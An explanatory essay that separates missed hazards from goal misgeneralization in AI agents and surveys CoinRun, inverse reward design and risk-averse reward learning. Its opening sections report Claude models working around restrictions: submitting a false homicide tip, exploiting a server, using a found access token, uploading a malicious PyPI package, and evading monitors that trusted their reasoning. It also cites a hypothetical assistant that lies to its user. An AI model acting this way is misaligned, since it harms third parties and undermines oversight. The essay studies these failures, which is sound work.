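In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described what the company's Claude models had done on real websites during tests and everyday work. Anthropic grouped the cases into four categories:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee
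- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool that fetches web pages

The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) covers the best-known case and quotes the company's account at length. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On July 18 it reached a police web page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

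The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic did not discover the submission until late September.

The model's instructions did not explicitly name this hazard. They prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission, but in Anthropic's words, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A fabricated witness statement in a murder case could reasonably count as destructive, but the model would have had to infer that itself.

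But someone wrote those instructions for one test, so a gap in them does not show a gap in the model's safety training. A model able to write a plausible witness statement very likely knew what such statements are for. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model knew what a tip was but did not consider that the form was real. It had enough information on the page to realize this, unlike the car that could not distinguish an ambulance from a van.

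### Agents that met a restriction and went around it

Most of the October cases look even less like missing hazards. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee.

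Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task as given. Unlike a robot at the top of an unfamiliar staircase, these agents got a signal that something was wrong, either an unreachable tool or a fee, but they treated it as part of the problem to solve.

A missing training case could still have contributed. A model might recognize a barrier without having learned that finding a token on a public page does not give it permission to use it. But other explanations also fit, including unclear instructions and a strong tendency to finish tasks, and the events alone do not show which is right.

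According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test prompts had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. The summary adds that ambiguous tasks also come up every day in real use, so Anthropic combines training with other layers of protection. The company is modifying its training, Fortune reports, but has acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

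### Experiments on the causes

The October cases resemble four earlier, more serious incidents with better evidence about their causes. Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents in September 2026. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems.

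In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic has also said that its view of the October cases may change with further analysis.

To test the explanation, the researchers restarted models partway through the recorded runs, changed the evidence they were given, and checked whether their actions changed. This comes close to an experiment that separates missing information from other causes. The results differed between models.

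Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, because its name matched the fictional target's and the exercise network could reach it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so missing information was probably part of the cause in this case.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Clearer evidence that they were real had little effect on its actions, although the model then acknowledged possible real-world harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of the model were shown individual outputs from the run without the preceding context,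 they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but it did not use it properly during the run.

Anthropic describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. It looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no definitive root cause. The same kind of reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests training did not directly reward it.

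Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is the best evidence in the assessment that broader training helps, but it doesn't show that a missing exercise caused the incidents, because training can reduce a problem even if a lack of training didn't cause it.

The company found that its testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. That gap helps explain why nobody expected the behaviour, but not why the model behaved that way.

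Anthropic has since simulated the situation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time that was true, so the 30% may not reflect what they would do on the real internet.

Some of the company's monitors would have caught the real incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, detected these behaviours reliably in tests. But monitors that rely on an agent's account of its situation can repeat the agent's mistakes. Those that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the models' written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because they wrongly classified the environment as a simulation based on that reasoning.

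In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An agent can stop at an obstacle only if the software around it allows it to, and researchers have also tested what agents do when they have an explicit option to quit.

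## The CoinRun agent and how goal misgeneralization differs

When an agent recognizes a restriction and works around it, as Anthropic's models did, training may have given it a goal its developers never intended. In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. A missed hazard can look much the same, because in both cases the agent keeps acting competently and the result is bad. But the two problems need different fixes, so developers need to know which one they have.

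### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

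For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves, so no amount of training on them could favour one goal over the other.

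An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. For their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, and the difference may just be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

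In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that could not see it, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall that ended every training level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, had learned something different. Its predictions peaked just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

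Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent learned to collect the coin anywhere in the level even when its position in training varied only within the last fifth.

Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region.

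### Losing the goal and losing the ability

An agent in a new setting can also stop doing anything sensible, which is called capability misgeneralization. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a change in contrast that corrupts a CoinRun agent's picture of the game. This failure is usually less dangerous than goal misgeneralization, because an agent that acts incoherently is less likely to reach a very bad state than one that steadily pursues the wrong goal.

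To tell the two apart formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum is over goals R that the agent might be pursuing. The right-hand sum is over "devices" d, which are fixed rules that map each possible observation to an action without pursuing a goal. In each sum, η is the prior probability of a goal or device. The agent's behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

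The researchers tried this on paths in a gridworld. A path straight to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random unless it came across a memorized route.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, by which they mean that a little extra tuning would be enough to make it do so. Their definition applies to any learning system and does not require the system to represent a goal explicitly.

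### The case for counting a missed hazard as a wrong goal

Armstrong and colleagues' version of the definition makes it easy to argue that a missed hazard is the same thing. Let R be the true reward and π^R the best policy for it. An agent with policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is some other reward R′ such that

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ in the source task}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ in the target task}$$

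The delivery robot learned its job in a warehouse without stairs. For simplicity, we can treat harm as a deduction, so the designers' true reward is R = r − c, where r rewards delivering parcels and c penalizes falls. In the warehouse c is always 0, so the same policy is best for both r and r − c. In a building with stairs the best policies differ, and the robot follows the one that is best for r. Setting R′ = r satisfies the definition exactly.

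The two failures also have the same cause, which is that training never required the agent to tell the intended goal from a simpler one. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the CoinRun training levels, so an agent that just moved right still reached it. The warehouse had no stairs, so an agent could learn to deliver parcels there without learning to avoid falling downstairs.

Some researchers already use "goal misgeneralization" this broadly. Armstrong and colleagues' examples include a self-driving car that hits a jaywalker after training on images of pedestrians. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, as a possible case. They suggest that its fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". This explanation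 describes a missing hazard, though they don't call it that. They also say the cause could instead be that OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong and the agent scores well by it. Suppose a robot's reward function penalizes falls, but no falls happened in training. If the robot later falls, it scores badly on its own reward, so this is goal misgeneralization. If the reward function has no such penalty, the robot scores well even when it falls down the stairs, and the failure is reward misspecification, though the robot behaves identically in both cases.

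Shah and colleagues' extra condition rules out other cases. If a robot cannot detect stairs, a little tuning cannot teach it to avoid them, so Shah and colleagues would classify its fall as a failure of capability.

### What the broad definition leaves out

The broad reading is too permissive because it can cover almost anything. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that rewards the agent for whatever it already does. Any oversight can therefore be described as the agent faithfully pursuing a reward that leaves something out.

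Saying that an agent has a goal is informative only if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to infer the goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 108 agents that had learned to fetch coloured shapes in mazes. They offered each agent every pair of 24 objects (276 pairs) and recorded which object it reached first. They used some of the pairs to calculate one score per object, then used the scores to predict the results for the remaining pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Training had not required this consistency, because each agent had trained with only one object in the maze at a time.

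It is useful to describe these agents as having goals, and their training partly explained which goals they had. They tended to follow an object's shape more than its colour, and they kept goals from a first stage of training after a second stage. Which cue an agent follows still depends on the set-up. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, trained to reach a yellow line, followed colour instead, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

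This kind of test would show that the delivery robot strongly prefers the parcel's destination and has no preference for the bottom of the stairs. Langosco and colleagues' formula would probably give the same answer. The robot takes an efficient path to the right address, so it would count as goal-directed under the formula, and its most probable goal would be the intended one. Calling the robot "a maximizer of r" is accurate but adds nothing to the statement that it has no term for falls.

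An observer also can't tell why the robot fell just by watching it. The robot might have predicted the fall and placed no value on avoiding it, or it might have been trying to avoid falls without knowing that stairs cause them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that an observer can't infer an agent's reward from its behaviour without assumptions about how the agent plans. To separate the two explanations, the observer has to change the situation and see what the agent does.

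### Does the agent go out of its way?

One useful change is to move the hazard off the agent's route. An agent that pursues the bad outcome will detour to reach it, whereas an agent that merely lacks a term for the harm will cause it only when the harm lies on the way to something else.

A test like the one with the invisible coin could measure this. A tester would put the hazard in random places and count how often the agent runs into it, then replace it with a harmless marker that the agent can't see and count again. If the agent crosses the marker in 30% of runs and also hits the real hazard in 30%, it is indifferent to the hazard. Hitting the hazard in 80% of runs would mean that something attracts the agent to it, and 5% would mean that the agent has learned some caution.

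The CoinRun agent strongly prefers moving right and is nearly indifferent to the coin. The household robots that pulled supports out from under heavy objects look indifferent to the harm, since they mostly moved just as they did in the safe scenes, but they were doing the job they had been given.

### Does telling it help?

An agent that lacks only information should change its behavior when it gets that information. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that books restaurant tables for Alice and her friends. Then a pandemic begins. An assistant that simply hadn't heard about the pandemic would switch to video calls as soon as Alice asked. Their assistant has learned the goal of getting people into restaurants, so it argues with her and falsely says that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

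In another experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited them in a wrong order, the agent still followed and did far worse than it would have by moving randomly. It could observe its penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

With language-model agents, developers can put the warning in the prompt. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 90 computer tasks that were harmful in context, ambiguous or impossible. On average, the models showed an intention to proceed anyway in 80.8% of tasks. A prompt to pause before each step and consider safety and context cut the rate from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4.

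The prompt to consider safety named no particular danger, so where it worked, the model must already have been able to recognize the problem. Missing information can't explain some of the remaining failures. One user asked an agent to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them. Given the safety prompt, o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command.

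The result is easier to interpret when the warning works. If it fails, the agent may have the wrong goal, or it may be unable to act on what it knows, like the kitchen robots that named hazards and left them in place. The same ambiguity remained in Anthropic's restarted runs, where clearer evidence that the environment was real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar main distinction. It calls harm "misalignment" if the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent, and a "mistake" if the system does not know that its action will cause harm. Goal misgeneralization falls under misalignment. If an assistant has not been told that a user is at a funeral and jokes about death, that is a mistake.

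But the document uses "know" broadly, to cover anything the system could in principle predict, even if it cannot put it into words. On that reading, a robot that falls because it has no stairs detector has made a mistake, while a robot that puts a plastic bowl in a hot pan is arguably misaligned if its language model can explain why plastic melts. Many of the hazards that language-model agents miss would arguably count as misalignment too, even though no rival goal is involved.

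### Moving the coin and adding the hazard

Designers can fix the CoinRun agent by varying the coin's position in the training levels, without changing the reward. Rearranging familiar objects would not help a robot that has never encountered stairs. Its designers have to add stairs to the training data and make sure that falls are penalized.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the condition precise. With all returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still fall more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. Suppose training stops once the agent is within ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, training can produce an agent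 that pursues the wrong goal and falls more than βC short in deployment.

For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing and a shortfall of 0.02 is acceptable in training, an agent with the wrong goal can still pass. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C is 0.8, its shortfall in deployment is more than 0.72.

Their remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, the gap between its return and the best possible one. If the agent always heads for the corner of a maze, the adversary moves the cheese elsewhere. They prove that an agent within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment. In their gridworld experiments, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, though not in every case.

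The proof assumes that developers can train on the distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there. A novel hazard can violate both assumptions. If the simulator cannot produce stairs, the adversary cannot choose them. If the simulator can produce stairs but the reward does not penalize falling, a robot that tumbles down them on the quickest route has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by picking that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare situations and leave the problem to future work.

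Better predictions can also help when an agent fails to foresee a hazard, but they can make matters worse when it has the wrong goal. Suppose a robot's cost function penalizes water damage, but its model of the world does not predict that thin ice breaks. A more accurate model would keep it off the pond. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, a more accurate model may just make it pursue that goal more competently.

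### A gridworld with both faults

An agent can have the wrong goal and also face a hazard that was absent from its source task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize it badly.

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld is a partial example. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often gone after the early part, but the agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

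We can add an invented hazard to this example. The target grid has nettles, which were absent in training and grow mostly around the apples. The designers would count each walk through them as a loss of 3 points. The table gives made-up but plausible totals for the part of an episode after the monsters have gone.

| Training | Apples | Nettles crossed | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes, no nettles | 4 | 2 | −2 |
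| Long episodes, no nettles | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Short episodes, nettles charged | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Long episodes, nettles charged | 17 | 0 | 17 |

A separate check identifies each fault. When no monsters are present, the original agent prefers shields to apples, so it has the wrong goal. It crosses nettles exactly as often as it would cross invisible markers in the same places, so it is indifferent to nettles. A warning signal would not help, because this small network could not interpret a signal that never appeared in training.

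Longer episodes correct the agent's goal but make the outcome worse. The agent now goes after apples, which takes it into the nettles, and its true score drops from −2 to −10. Its recorded reward, which leaves out nettles, rises from 4 to 20, so the developers would see only an improvement. Penalizing nettles first avoids the drop. The agent still hoards shields for a while, but without getting stung, and longer episodes can then raise its score from 4 to 17.

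## A robot that meets lava its designer forgot

Penalizing contact with nettles works only if the designers think of nettles first. Inverse reward design (IRD) is meant for hazards the designers forget. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) introduces the method with a story about Alice, an engineer whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot reaches a field of lava. Because she never considered lava, her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in.

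An ordinary agent treats the written reward as the definition of its task, while an IRD agent treats it as evidence about what Alice wanted in the places where she tested it. Her tests included no lava, so her reward provides no evidence about lava. The agent therefore stays uncertain about what Alice wants when it meets lava, and plans cautiously.

### The written reward as evidence

Let φ(ξ) count how many cells of each terrain a route ξ crosses, and let w hold one weight per terrain, so that the route's reward is w·φ(ξ). Alice's true weights are w\*, but she cannot write them down exactly. She writes a proxy w̃ instead and checks it in a training world M̃. IRD assumes that she is more likely to write a given proxy if it produces behaviour she would truly value in that world:

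$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count of the robot's routes in M̃ when it follows w̃, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a distribution over the true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

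P(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) adds up the exponential term over all the proxies that Alice could have written.

In a world without lava, the robot crosses zero lava cells whatever Alice writes. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z̃(w), so changing it affects neither. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the distribution of the lava weight remains the same as in the prior, as it does for the stairs weight in the warehouse.

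This is true even if Alice's proxy includes a number for lava. Proxies with +100 and −100 produce the same behaviour in the training world, so the formula gives the same result for both. That is sensible if the number got there by accident. But if Alice remembered lava and deliberately wrote −100, her number still has no effect unless she also puts some lava in the training world.

Z̃(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for each possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample a limited number of proxies or use a shortcut. In the shortcut, the robot works out how it would behave in the training world under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the reward from those demonstrations. This makes IRD closely resemble ICRL, except that IRD stays uncertain about whatever the demonstrations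 leave open instead of permitting it.

### Three guesses about lava

Suppose the robot draws three possible lava weights from its distribution: +4, −1 and −9. Each dirt cell subtracts 1 point. A short route crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and a longer route crosses eight dirt cells and no lava. Both end at the target, so the reward for arriving doesn't affect the comparison.

| Sampled lava weight | Short route | Dry route | Dry minus short |
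|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 1 | −8 | −9 |
| −1 | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| −9 | −12 | −8 | +4 |
| Average | −5 | −8 | −3 |
| Worst | −12 | −8 | −9 |

A robot that maximizes average reward takes the short route, since −5 beats −8. It may have computed its uncertainty with great care, but it makes no use of it, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top \phi(\xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}[w]^\top \phi(\xi)$$

Only the average lava weight, here −2, matters. Three samples of exactly −2 would lead to the same plan, even though the robot would then be sure that lava is only slightly worse than dirt.

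Risk-averse planning chooses the route that does best under a pessimistic reading of the reward. In its simplest form, the robot picks

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} \; w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

where the w_i are the samples. The short route's worst score is −12, so the robot takes the dry one. If all three samples had been −2, the short route's worst score would have been −5 and the robot would have crossed the lava. Its plan now depends on how uncertain it is.

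It also depends on luck, since the robot would have crossed had it drawn only +4 and −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it much more reliable to take the minimum separately at each step, so that every cell gets its own worst sample. They think this is because the robot then needs only one bad sample for each kind of terrain, instead of a single sample that is bad for all of them. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains and each sample has an even chance of giving any one of them a bad weight. With ten samples, there is a 26% chance that none is bad for all three terrains, but only a 0.3% chance that some terrain has no bad sample.

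The drawback of taking the worst case at each step is extra caution. If one sample gives lava −9 and swamp +4, and another gives the reverse, a route through one cell of each scores −5 under either sample. Scoring each cell by its worst case gives −18.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a gridworld whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared an agent that used IRD to plan cautiously with one that took the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

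In the two easier versions, the robot had a sensor reading for each terrain. In one, the lava indicator had never been active in training. In the other, two sensors always agreed during training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A literal agent that relied on the wrong sensor headed for the lava. The IRD agent could not tell which sensor Alice meant her reward to depend on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized. It reliably avoided the lava in both versions.

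The harder versions had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice wanted the target to score +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, she collected 1,000 examples of these three terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to the scores. The results were similar to those of the easier versions, and IRD still kept the robot away from lava.

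Ignoring the random variation between cells, three known terrains can determine at most three combinations of the 50 weights. The other 47 combinations stay at their prior, and lava's readings will usually depend on some of them. Rewards that punish lava therefore fit the training world as well as rewards that don't, and cautious planning takes those that punish lava into account.

Every method did worse in the other version, where Alice first trained a classifier to sort each cell into dirt, grass or target, and then assigned her scores to those classes. The classifier had to put lava into one of the three classes, and a single lava cell labelled "target" is enough to attract a literal agent. If a map has five lava cells and each has a 10% chance of getting that label, the chance of at least one false target is 41%.

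The IRD agent could still read the 50 raw numbers, but its inference became harder. Alice's reward now depended on the classes, a non-linear function of those numbers, while the agent could consider only linear rewards. It had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

Lava covered only 5% of each test map, so the robot could usually go around it. The experiment does not show what a cautious robot would do if every route crossed something new.

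### The worst case compared with what?

Adding the same features to every option should not change a robot's plan. It doesn't if the robot maximizes its average score, but it can if the robot plans for the worst case. In the last column of the table, the short route is the reference point, so it scores 0 under every sample. The dry route then scores −9, −4 or +4. Its worst score, −9, is below 0, so the most cautious choice is now the short route through the lava.

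Under the first of the same samples, the dry route earns 9 points less than the short route. When the short route is the reference, that shortfall counts as the worst possible outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reference option always wins such a comparison unless another option beats it under every sample.

They tried three reference points. If the starting position scores 0 under every sample, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. A second choice is the typical behaviour in the training world, which contains no lava, so that departures from it count as risky. The third adjusts each sample for the total reward available in the test world. Typical training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. (Side-effect penalties need a baseline too, for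 a related reason.)

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a small map with white and red cells whose penalties are unknown. In the only demonstration, the expert stays on white. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions that could explain this and looked for the policy with the best average over the worst 5% of them. When they scored policies by total reward, the best one took a short cut through a red cell, because some of the reward functions penalized white heavily and red only slightly more. When they scored policies by reward relative to the expert's, the best one avoided red completely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the same comparison with the expert, so entering areas that the demonstrator never visited counts as riskier.

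Brown and colleagues also object to planning purely for the worst case. A car that meets a strange object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets a strange floor pattern risks much less by carrying on. They therefore let the user put a weight of λ on the average and 1 − λ on the worst cases. In the lava example, if the worst cases are the worst third of the samples, the short route scores −12 + 7λ, and the robot crosses the lava once λ exceeds 4/7.

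### Gold, and lava that the model cannot express

A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the new terrain in the table were worth 20 points a cell, the robot would still take the dry route, because its three samples would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect robots will need to go back to the designer with questions.

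Their method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the truth. They mention that the set probably wouldn't include one if terrain were encoded by colour. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, made of equal parts red and green. A linear reward scores grass as the green weight, lava as the red weight, and the target as their sum. Any such reward that scores the target above grass must therefore give lava a positive score. With Alice's scores, lava is worth 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, more than the target. Worst-case planning can't help, because every reward that fits the training world gives lava a positive score.

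This failure is more dangerous than the one with gold, because the robot with the colour sensor enters the lava without signalling any uncertainty. The robot that misses the gold wastes an opportunity, and an engineer can see that it is acting cautiously.

Alice might also make systematic mistakes, but the model assumes she usually picks good proxies and otherwise errs at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave studies with real designers to later work.

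### Learning caution from demonstrations

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a robot that has no written reward, only recordings of a person driving it. The person drove in an area of a simulated village that had no mud, keeping almost entirely to asphalt and avoiding grass. Standard inverse reinforcement learning left the weight for mud at its starting value of 0 and gave grass −0.304, so the robot preferred mud to grass.

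Their method considers 64 possible reward functions, in which each of the three terrains can have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. It measures uncertainty about each terrain's weight by entropy, which is 1 if all four values are equally likely and 0 if one value is certain. A terrain whose entropy reaches a threshold gets the lowest weight, −2, and any other terrain gets its average weight. The robot then plans with a single set of weights, which takes less computation during deployment than comparing many samples.

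The table shows the share of time the robot spent in mud, averaged over five runs per scenario. The informed prior includes the designers' existing preferences between terrains.

| Scenario | Standard method | Cautious, uniform prior | Cautious, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 20.9% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 89.9% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, avoiding mud made the route about 60% longer. In the third, the robot with the uniform prior took a slightly shorter route than the standard one.

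These are good results, but the rule for uncertain terrain did not produce them. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, both below the 0.99 threshold, so mud got its average weight in both cases. With the uniform prior, that average was already −0.5 before the robot saw any demonstrations, because the four possible weights average −0.5, and it ended at −0.687. The experiment is better evidence for a pessimistic prior than for risk-averse planning.

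Ellis and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.95 would have given −2 to both mud and grass under the uniform prior. Because the driver had avoided grass, the recordings contained little evidence about how bad it was, and the rule would have treated it like terrain nobody had seen. The method also needs a mud detector, and here the simulator supplied perfect terrain labels.

### Questions for the designer

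Designers can also use the uncertainty that IRD computes to choose where to test. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) search a large set of simulated driving scenes for the one that would reveal most about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward to work in that scene too, and the search starts again. One search found a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

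Fourteen robotics experts tried the method. The rewards they designed with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed with random scenes or with scenes picked for heavy traffic. But He and Dragan warn that a robot may still fail in unexpected ways if the real world differs drastically from the simulated scenes.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the agent keep asking questions after deployment. The agent collects a batch of the environments it has met and proposes several reward functions. For each environment, a person chooses the reward function that produces the best behaviour. Until the answers arrive, the agent plans cautiously, using either the average reward minus its variance or the worst sampled reward.

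One experiment introduced new features with each batch. The agent reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. Cautious planning cut the variance of its reward almost in half while the agent was still very uncertain. However, the agent's description of the world already included the new features, set to 0 until they appeared, and a program that knew the true reward gave the answers.

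The cautious agent sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and notes that a heavy penalty on variance could even lead the agent to choose a harmful action. If the penalty is 100 times the variance, an action with a certain reward of −50 beats one with an average reward of 10 and a variance of 1, which scores 10 − 100 = −90.

### Larger tests in 2026

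Lavaland's maps are tiny, but newer methods for estimating uncertainty about rewards can handle much larger problems. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained one such method on raw pixels from two Atari games. They first illustrate the method with a grid that has one tile of unknown reward. An agent that maximizes its average estimate steps onto the tile, because it values that step at 8.0 and going around at 5.2. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations, the value of the step drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

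The benefit was much smaller on 100 random gridworlds, where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour scores 100. Planning for the worst 10% of plausible rewards raised the agent's average score under those rewards only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and its score under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. With a slower, more exact way of sampling rewards, the worst-case score rose from 59.9 to 62.1, and the score under the true reward hardly changed. Cautious planning needs good estimates of the unlikely, very bad rewards, which are the hardest to estimate.

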